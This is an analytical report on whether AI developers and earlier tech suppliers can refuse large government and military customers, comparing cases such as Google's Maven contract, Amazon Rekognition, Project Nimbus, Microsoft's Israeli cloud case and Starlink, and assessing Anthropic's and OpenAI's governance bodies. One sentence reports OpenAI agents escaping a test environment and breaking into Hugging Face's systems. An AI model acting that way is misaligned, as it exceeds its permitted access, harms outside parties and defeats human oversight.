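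A developer that needs these customers' money can investigate them slowly without changing its policy, so they don't have to threaten to leave. Distillers are an exception because they may be building a competitor, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to stop them. Its willingness to block them is poor evidence that it would cut off a profitable customer who breaks a rule on surveillance.

### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

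In September 2025 Anthropic gave up some customers by barring companies with majority owners in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, wherever the companies operated and whether or not they had misused Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic did so because foreign subsidiaries could use Claude to advance military applications. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already restricted sales inside such countries, and the new rule closed a loophole for companies based elsewhere.

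Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could cost it revenue "in the hundreds of millions", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The estimate came from an Anthropic executive who spoke to the Financial Times, and Anthropic has not published the calculation. A loss of $100 million would have been 2.2% of its 2025 revenue, and $300 million would have been 6.5%. Relative to the company's size, a $300 million loss is similar to what Anthropic later earned from customers it caught breaking its rules.

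The ban shows that Anthropic would accept a substantial loss for a rule it wanted. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond if a large customer objected to a rule, because Anthropic's leaders already favoured tighter limits on China, and the ban probably pleased the US government, whose business Anthropic was seeking.

### How consumers reacted to OpenAI's Pentagon deal

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on 27 February 2026. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Over the four days to 3 March, deletions averaged three times the rate of the month before, and one-star reviews multiplied.

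Claude's daily downloads in the US roughly doubled in two days, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60%. It became the most popular iPhone app in the country, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by then it led across all phone systems. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting people import their stored memories from other chatbots.

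These figures make the losses look larger than they probably were. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many of those who left may never have paid. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday, but the total was only about 2% below the previous week's. Website visits, however, fell by 17%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so a shift that greatly changed Claude's figures could barely affect ChatGPT's.

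Lee's data end on 3 March, so they can't show how long the reaction lasted. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users that August, which rules out a lasting collapse but not a smaller loss of paying subscribers.

OpenAI tightened the contract's limits on surveillance on 2 March. The timing suggests that public anger helped, but lawyers and some of OpenAI's own staff were criticising the wording at the same time, and no public record shows how much influence they had compared with consumers. OpenAI kept the agreement, which still permits "all lawful purposes".

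### Many small customers against one large one

Many small customers together can match the revenue from one large customer. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI $100 million a year, about 417,000 people cancelling $20-a-month subscriptions would offset that revenue. Matching a top commercial account would take far more cancellations. Sacra reports that Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers provide 26% of its revenue, so nearly eight million of them would have to leave to cost it as much as losing one of its five largest customers.

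Consumers are also much harder to organise. The banks that objected to data retention had similar legal duties and an industry body through which their security chiefs could work with Anthropic, and they got a system built around their requirements. ChatGPT's users had only news coverage to go on. They could punish OpenAI for signing by deleting ChatGPT, but they couldn't read the full contract, propose wording or check whether OpenAI's filters were working.

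Consumers therefore have most influence when a decision is public and easy to understand, and when they can easily respond by switching to a competitor. A quiet exception for one agency meets none of these conditions. Consumer sympathy also would not easily have made up for the wider losses that Hegseth's ban threatened. If the ban had driven away customers who provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, the company would have needed about four million new subscribers at $20 a month to replace that revenue.

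## What earlier cloud and defence contracts show

Between 2018 and 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX had to decide what military or police customers could do with their technology. Most of these cases began before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so there has been more time to see whether the limits lasted. The useful questions in each case are how important the customer was to the supplier, who had the right to stop the use, what the supplier lost by refusing, and whether the limit lasted.

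### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage for Project Maven. The contract hardly mattered to Google's finances. Managers told staff it was worth $9 million, and even the possible $250 million a year mentioned in leaked internal emails would have been only about 0.2% of the company's 2017 revenue. Maven mattered more as a way into a new market. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), it was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government.

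The pressure to refuse came from employees. About 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, as Castelino reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), and nearly a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. But Google kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, and it did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). Letting the contract expire broke no promise, so Google never had to find out whether it could stop the Pentagon's use midway.

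Google may have given up more that October, when it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security approvals, so it might not have won anyway.

Objections from Google's employees changed what the company did, but other companies took over the work on Maven and the programme grew many times larger. Forbes reported in 2021 that Microsoft and Amazon had received about $50 million in subcontracts, and Palantir became the main software supplier. In May 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

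Google's limit on its own work lasted less than seven years. It deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concluded that employees' leverage now appears limited. Still, in October 2026 a group of researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, resigned over military sales, and others were preparing to leave, according to וולמן (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*. They argued that oversight of how customers use the systems was inadequate, and said colleagues were afraid to criticise the sales in case it damaged their careers.

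### Amazon's pause on police face recognition

Amazon's Rekognition service can compare a photograph of a face with a database of others. Police forces were very small customers for it. The Orlando police force was one of only two in a pilot programme, and it ended its test in June 2018, as Detrick reported in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (2018). The other, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid a few dollars a month, according to press reports at the time.

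Civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors had urged it to stop these sales. The American Civil Liberties Union had found in a 2018 test that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mug shots. Amazon disputed the test and kept selling. Fortune (2020) reports that Amazon later announced a one-year pause to give Congress time to write rules. The announcement came on 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and days after IBM had left the face recognition business.

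Amazon could impose the pause alone and lost almost no revenue from it. The pause also covered only direct sales to police, and Amazon kept supplying organisations such as Marinus Analytics, which gives police tools for finding victims of human trafficking, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*.

Congress did not pass the rules, but Amazon extended the pause in 2021. It did not say why or for how long, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHDH. In June 2024 its executives said the pause was still in force. A former employee, Charles Forrest, disputes this in a UK lawsuit, alleging that Amazon sold Rekognition to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon has not announced an end to the pause, so it may still be in force more than six years after it began, perhaps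 because it costs Amazon so little.

In November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in early 2024 to use Rekognition. Amazon Web Services (AWS) replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Even if The Guardian's report is accurate, Amazon would not have broken its promise to pause police sales, because that promise doesn't cover armies.

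### Two companies with the same customer

In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Microsoft also sold cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, but its terms gave it the right to act when journalists reported that the military was misusing the companies' services. Google and Amazon had reportedly given up that right.

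Nimbus was a small contract for a company of Google's size. Even if Google had received all $1.2 billion in a single year, it would have been less than 0.5% of its parent company's 2021 revenue. Israel nevertheless got strong terms. Neither supplier may shut down its services or deny them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). An investigation by +972 Magazine, The Guardian and Local Call, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, reported that the companies also can't suspend Israel's access if they change their own policies or believe Israel has broken their terms of service.

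Google has repeatedly said that its general cloud terms govern Nimbus, and those terms forbid uses that lead to injury, death or the loss of rights. The Intercept (2024) contradicted this, citing contract documents and an internal email that refer to an "adjusted" policy Google drafted with the Israeli government. The differences between the adjusted policy and the general terms are not publicly known. Google has also said that the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military workloads, but that describes Google's intent and doesn't limit what the customer may do.

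Google understood the risk before it signed the Project Nimbus contract with Israel. Its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that the customers included the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, and that Google's services could be linked to human rights violations, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald. Google also recognised in a confidential report that it would struggle to monitor how Israel used the services, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

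Israel's leverage probably came more from competition for the contract than from its budget. Microsoft also bid, and The Guardian reported that its bid suffered because the company refused some of Israel's demands. A supplier that insisted on the right to suspend service could therefore expect to lose to one that didn't.

The Jerusalem Post reports from the leaked documents that Google and Amazon also agreed to warn Israel if a foreign court forced them to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it. The company would identify the country by paying Israel an amount based on that country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. If the documents are accurate, the companies accepted a legal risk, which is a bigger concession than relaxing a usage policy.

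Outside pressure has not changed these terms. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon in late 2024 about the risks of Nimbus. More than a year and a half later, Amazon had not replied, and Google had promised a reply but not sent one.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Nine days later Microsoft said its standard terms prohibit this use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate (Microsoft, 2025). In late September it disabled the storage and AI services involved.

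In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees how the company had reached its decision. To protect customer privacy, he wrote, Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's data and had relied on its own financial records, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper. Its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get, so without the leak the company might never have enforced its rule.

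Microsoft lost little by refusing. The Guardian had earlier reported that the ministry bought about $10 million of engineering support from it in the first months of the war in Gaza. That figure excludes storage and computing, but Microsoft's yearly revenue was about $282 billion. Microsoft also kept most of the relationship, since it disabled only specified subscriptions and continued to provide cyber security to Israel.

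The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to AWS. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's limit stopped its own involvement but not the surveillance, much as Maven continued after Google left.

### Starlink before and after the Pentagon paid

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine's army soon depended on it. SpaceX, governments and private donors paid for it, and Musk could largely decide alone where the service would work.

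In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack Russia's fleet there, and he refused. The service had not been on in that area, according to Walter Isaacson, who corrected his 2023 biography of Musk on this point. The biography had said that Musk cut off a connection during the attack, and other accounts often say so too. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk did order a shutdown over other parts of Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

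SpaceX had little revenue to lose by imposing these limits. CNN reported that in September 2022 the company had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of the service, which it estimated at almost $400 million for the next year. Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. It depended on its supplier more than any other customer discussed here, and had the least influence over how the service could be used.

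In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. It kept the terms secret, though Bloomberg later put the contract at $23 million. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said that before the armed forces relied on a commercial service in operations, they needed assurance that it would be available. In September 2023 Musk said that Starlink should remain a civilian network, and that the US government would own and control a separate military network called Starshield.

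Outsiders can't tell exactly which rights SpaceX gave up. But paying for the service gave the Pentagon a contract to enforce, while Ukraine's access still depended on somebody else's decision. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied it. If the report is right, the American government could now make a threat that previously only SpaceX could make.

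### A dominant buyer with few suppliers

The US government is the only customer for companies that build nuclear submarines in the United States, and companies that build fighter jets there need its permission to sell them abroad. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. A supplier in such a market has almost no alternative, so the buyer can dictate many of the terms.

The Pentagon also has few alternatives. It reported in 2022 that the number of its large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. If one of them refuses a term, the Pentagon may have no other company that can build the aircraft it needs. Both sides would lose heavily if they stopped working together, so they usually settle.

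General AI models are different, because developers sell them mostly to businesses and consumers. A developer would move towards the submarine maker's position only if it built a large business around products made specially for the Pentagon.

### Whose licence applies by default

US government purchasing rules start from the supplier's terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for buying, has long required agencies to buy commercial software under "licenses customarily provided to the public", unless a term conflicts with federal law or the licence doesn't meet the government's needs.

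US law exempts federal agencies from only a fairly narrow set of standard licence terms. For example, a clause requiring the customer to pay the supplier's legal costs if someone sues has no effect, because an agency can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. The rest of the licence still stands. A ban on surveillance or weapons work doesn't raise the same problem, because an agency can legally agree not to use a product for a particular purpose.

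The exception for the government's needs leaves far more room, since the agency decides what it needs. An agency that wants to use a model for every lawful purpose can say that a licence with bans doesn't meet its needs, and negotiate another. "Any lawful use" terms therefore depart from the default, and an agency has to ask for them. If it buys a model on standard terms without asking for changes, the developer has a good argument that its usage policy applies.

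That argument has some weak points. The rule concerns software licences, while many agencies buy AI as an online service. Developers also revise their usage policies at any time, but the General Services Administration's standard terms don't let a supplier reduce the government's rights after signing unless the government agrees. A ban that was in the policy at the time of sale is therefore legally stronger than one the developer added later.

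### From one cloud supplier to four

The Pentagon planned to give JEDI, its $10 billion cloud contract, to a single company for up to ten years. It chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 after making little use of it. In December 2022 it signed a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for each order, and the orders can be worth up to $9 billion in total.

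The change improved the Pentagon's position if any one supplier objected to a use. Suppose an order creates value of 100 for the two sides to divide, and the supplier could earn 20 by using the same capacity elsewhere. With one supplier, the Pentagon would have to start a new competition if talks failed, a fallback worth perhaps 10. With three other companies already under contract, its fallback might be 60. If each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains, as in Nash's model, the result changes a lot:

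| | One supplier | Four suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon's fallback | 10 | 60 |
| Supplier's fallback | 20 | 20 |
| Value left to share | 70 | 20 |
| Pentagon ends up with | 45 | 70 |
| Supplier ends up with | 55 | 30 |

The numbers are invented. A supplier could take its share as a limit on use instead of money, and it has much less to bargain with when there are four suppliers.

Suppliers also came to lose less business by refusing work. A company that turned down JEDI over its principles gave up any chance at the whole contract for as long as ten years. Under the replacement, it can decline one order and compete for the next. This makes it easier for a supplier with scruples to stay in the market, but its refusal is less likely to stop the work, because the order goes to one of the other three suppliers.

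The Pentagon bought AI in a similar way in July 2025, so it had other suppliers to turn to when Anthropic refused its terms in 2026.

### What deters AI firms from defence work

Maven left an impression that AI companies avoid the Pentagon on ethical grounds. Andrew Bowne tested this by surveying executives for a doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Bowne invited 370 US-based firms whose products could have military uses, and 111 completed the survey. About half of those were early-stage start-ups, and only 11 were public companies.

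He asked what influenced their decisions not to work with the Pentagon, and let them choose as many reasons as they liked. Of the 104 who answered:

| Reason | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Lengthy process | 68% |
| Complexity of process | 60% |
| Intellectual property concerns | 35% |
| Limited ability to negotiate | 32% |
| Too costly | 23% |
| Public perception | 12% |
| Ethical concerns | 8% |

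Contracting burdens deterred far more firms than ethical concerns did, though time and complexity mattered more than cost. Firms gave similar answers when Bowne asked which contract requirements would stop them from working with the Pentagon. More than half named unlimited government rights in their software or data, and a similar share named a wait of over six months for funding. Only 9% named potential use on a weapon system. About 65% were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their products for lethal purposes, while 11% were not.

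The sample probably understates ethical objections. The firms chose to take part, and about 77% had already worked for the Pentagon. A company that rejects military work on principle has little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about military contracts. Employees' objections had still caused business problems for some respondents. One start-up reported losing 12 job candidates after they learned of its small defence research contract, and said the contract had made it harder to raise money.

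Bowne asked firms about defence work in general, years before the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of the most capable models. A firm can be happy to supply an army and still want to rule out one use. The most relevant finding may be that 26% would turn down a contract over mandatory, non-negotiable clauses of any kind. To attract most of these firms, a government would do better to speed up its contracts than to argue about ethics.

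### The cases compared

| Case | Customer's weight | Who could stop the use | Cost of refusing | Did the limit last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Tiny, but a way into a large market | Google, by not renewing | Small at first; possibly a chance at JEDI | Until 2025; others did the work meanwhile |
| Amazon and police, 2020 | Negligible | Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes, by Amazon's account, which a lawsuit disputes |
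| Google, Amazon and Nimbus, 2021 | Small | Neither company, according to reports | Probably the contract | The companies reportedly gave up the right to enforce one |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | Small | Microsoft, under its standard terms | Little; most work continued | No reversal announced; the unit reportedly planned to use AWS |
| Starlink before June 2023 | Little or no profit | Musk | Little revenue | Until the Pentagon began paying, at least |
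| Starlink after June 2023 | Small contract, but a major SpaceX customer | Unclear, because the terms are secret | Potentially much more | Unclear |

None of these customers provided a large share of its supplier's revenue, so size explains less than contract terms about who got their way. Microsoft could impose limits because its standard terms still applied, while Google and Amazon had reportedly agreed not to. Suppliers mostly imposed limits when they had little to lose by refusing, so these cases are a poor guide to what a developer would do if a customer provided a fifth of its revenue.

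AI models also go out of date faster than cloud storage or satellite links. Guaranteed storage can meet most of a customer's needs for years, but guaranteed access to today's model may leave the customer with an outdated product within months. A no-suspension term like the one reported for Nimbus would therefore protect an AI customer only if it also covered new versions. Frequent updates give the developer leverage that a cloud company lacks, because the developer can decline to supply the next model without cutting off the current one. They also give the customer regular opportunities to ask for looser behaviour, and an update can add or remove limits, to either side's advantage, without a change to the contract.

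The other difference is that an AI developer can build some of its limits into the product. Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance only by closing accounts, after a newspaper had told it where to look. A model trained to refuse such work can do so when the request is made, even on a network the developer can't see and even if the contract permits the work. But a developer can't say precisely which requests its model will refuse, whereas Musk could draw the edge of Starlink's coverage on a map. A customer that holds a copy of the model's weights can also retrain the model to comply.

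## How to test whether a company's governance can refuse a large customer

In most of those earlier cases, the supplier's managers decided whether to refuse and could later change their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some power to a body outside management. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and has its own safety and security committee. Either body could in principle support a chief executive who refuses a customer, or restrain one who wants to give in.

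### The five tests

1. Does the body have authority over usage rules and contracts? A power to veto a contract is worth much more here than a power to replace directors after they have signed it.
2. Does it learn of a deal in time? Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to answer his ultimatum. A committee that meets every quarter would have found out afterwards.
3. Are its members free of financial interest? Shares are the obvious problem, but a member who runs one of the company's large customers also has a conflict.
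4. Who can remove the members or amend their powers? If managers can do either, the body can refuse only what managers are willing to see refused.
5. Has it ever said no, and did the decision last?

A good result on one test can't make up for a bad one on another. For example, a committee with a full veto can't block a contract that nobody has told it about.

| Test | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and safety committee |
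| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Approval right over safety and security, which may or may not cover customer contracts |
| Notice | A right to advance notice of some major transactions | The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings |
| Financial interest | Trustees are paid but hold no shares | Most members also sit on the company's board, and two run customers |
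| Removal and amendment | Founders and employees together can overrule it | Changes need the foundation's approval, and some need notice to state officials |
| Record | Not publicly established | Two formal requests to delay a model |

### What a public benefit corporation's duty allows

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

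The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Under Delaware's corporation statute, directors meet their duty to balance those interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. A court would therefore probably uphold directors who refused an army's request because they feared mass surveillance, as well as directors who accepted it because they thought a well-equipped democratic army benefits humanity.

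Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion over which customers to serve, and could usually defend a refusal as good for the company's reputation. The public benefit form helps most when a refusal plainly costs shareholders money. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The price was so high that directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they distrusted Musk. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

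Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the valuation expected before Anthropic went public, 2% would have been worth about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and a small fund could meet it. If an agency used Claude to analyse an American's location records, that person could not sue on this ground without buying shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the public benefit corporation form lets directors consider other people's interests without making directors accountable to them. A stockholder with standing might also sue because directors gave up too much revenue for a principle.

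### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits. Anthropic's prospectus describes the directors elected through this share as a majority of the board, but the trust can't choose all of them freely. According to Ortutay, it elects three of the seven directors alone, and other stockholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

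Suppose Anthropic's managers want to accept an "any lawful use" term. The trust's three directors vote against it and the three elected by stockholders vote for it, so the seventh director decides. If that director sides with management, the trust can't appoint someone else unless the committee agrees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister.

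The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't help choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. If most of them can't agree, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares, so a split among the founders over refusing a customer could leave the decision to outside investors. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Investors angry about a lost contract would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

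#### Authority and notice

The trust has no direct say over a contract. Gadinis pointed out that it can't make the directors' everyday decisions for them, and would have to remove them if it disagreed. It might not be able to remove a majority. The board must consult the trust on changes to the safety framework, so the trust has a clearer role there than in changes to the usage policy.

The board's safety and risk committee may be a more practical check. KSL identified its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose Narasimhan and seems to have chosen Liddell too, since *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), concludes by elimination that no other stockholder elected him. A director or investor should ask whether the committee reviews large customer contracts or only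 the risks of new models.

Before the share sale, the trust had a right to advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. A contract that gave a customer its own copy of Claude might require notice, but one that only let the customer do more with Claude probably wouldn't. The trustees may hear of such a contract anyway, because they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, as Weinberg reported in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

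#### Financial interest

Weinberg also reported that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a chief executive can't threaten to replace a difficult trustee. It would still help to know who sets their pay.

The founders have far more at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, worth about $21 billion at the valuation expected before the share sale. If refusing a customer reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, each founder would lose about $210 million on paper. But they have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so only about $43 million of that loss would fall on the shares they plan to keep. Their voting control doesn't depend on how many shares they own.

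#### How the trust's powers can change

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that others could override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned, when little about the trust was public, that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found that the charter required a stockholder vote above a set threshold for this, along with the approval of at least 75% of the board, which would be six directors on a board of seven.

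The charter in force in early October 2026 had no provision for overriding the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required its consent and a large majority of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, under the structure in the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. This arrangement protects the trust from public investors and from Amazon and Google, whose shares mostly carry no vote. It protects the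 trust much less if the founders decide the trust is an obstacle and can persuade the staff.

Outsiders can't easily defend the trust either. Anthropic's own lawyers, who helped design it, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust agreement may be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

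#### What the 2026 refusal says about the trust

The trust's part in Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is unclear. Dario Amodei conducted the talks and announced the refusal in February 2026. According to Kingston, a business ethics professor, directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only on 14 April, when Narasimhan joined. The trustees may well have advised Amodei or strengthened his resolve, but their appointees alone could not have outvoted him.

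The trust soon lost its majority. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. It was left with three of the six occupied seats, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. A body meant to restrain management should fill its vacancies faster.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or weaken the foundation's rights, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting. That notice period is seven times as long as Hegseth's ultimatum,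 but it applies to governance changes, not customer contracts.

The conditions give OpenAI's directors a stricter duty than Anthropic's on safety and security issues. On these issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee has an approval right over the company's actions in this area and can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

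The directors therefore have to ignore what a Pentagon contract is worth if its limits count as safety and security issues, but can otherwise weigh the revenue as usual. The committee oversees practices for "model development and deployment", and putting a model on a classified network is arguably deployment. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring. The group has asked OpenAI to say whether the committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

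Even with authority over a contract, the committee would need information and time. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and see what the board sees. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee also can't act on something that management hasn't noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

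The foundation's board also overlaps heavily with the company's. By September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition requiring at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring, which left OpenAI about a month to comply. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles as a customer on its website. Either might reasonably favour the kind of data-retention terms that large banks won from developers in 2026. Nothing suggests that they have used their seats for this, but a board that has to judge customers' demands should know which of its directors run customer companies.

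OpenAI's committee has the better record of saying no. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that management had not resisted. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers that criticism. But delaying a product is easier than refusing a customer, because the company usually still gets the revenue later.

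### The lesson of November 2023

OpenAI's old nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company, but it still failed to remove Altman in November 2023. It dismissed him, reportedly in part over safety, then gave way when nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

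OpenAI's board could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't run the company without its staff. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft was willing to hire them and already had rights to the technology. In Emerson's terms, the board depended on the employees more than they depended on the board.

Anyone testing a board's power to refuse a customer should ask who would have to carry out the decision and what alternatives those people have. If the refusal is on ethical grounds, the staff might support it, as the 2018 protests at Google suggest. It would be much harder to sustain if the employees sided with the customer, or if the customer also supplied the company's computers. A board that tries to refuse and fails can also lose its powers. Audacy traces the company's restructuring to the crisis.

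### Companies without a separate body

No body independent of management and shareholders is responsible for defending usage rules at Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. Special shares give Google's co-founders a majority of the votes in its parent company, and Musk received shares with extra votes before SpaceX went public in June 2026. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors answer to investors in general.

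Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019 and disbanded it less than two weeks later, after employees objected to one of the members. The council had no power over contracts.

These companies can still refuse. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit, and Google let its Maven contract expire. But managers made those decisions when they had little to lose, and Google's managers later dropped the pledge Google made after Maven without needing anyone else's consent. A controlling shareholder can make a company harder to pressure, because a large customer can't appeal to anyone above that person, but the company's limits then last only as long as that person wants them to.

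### Objections to relying on governance

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only when enough of them leave. On that view, anyone judging whether Anthropic would refuse a customer should study the founders rather than the trustees. The events of 2026 support this for now. The founders' share also makes refusal safer for them, because public investors can't vote them out over a lost contract. The trust matters more if the founders change their minds or leave. If they change their minds, its influence is doubtful, since it would be opposing the people with a say over its seventh director and its own future. If they leave, it could become the most powerful group in the company, with trustees who might never have had to use that power before.

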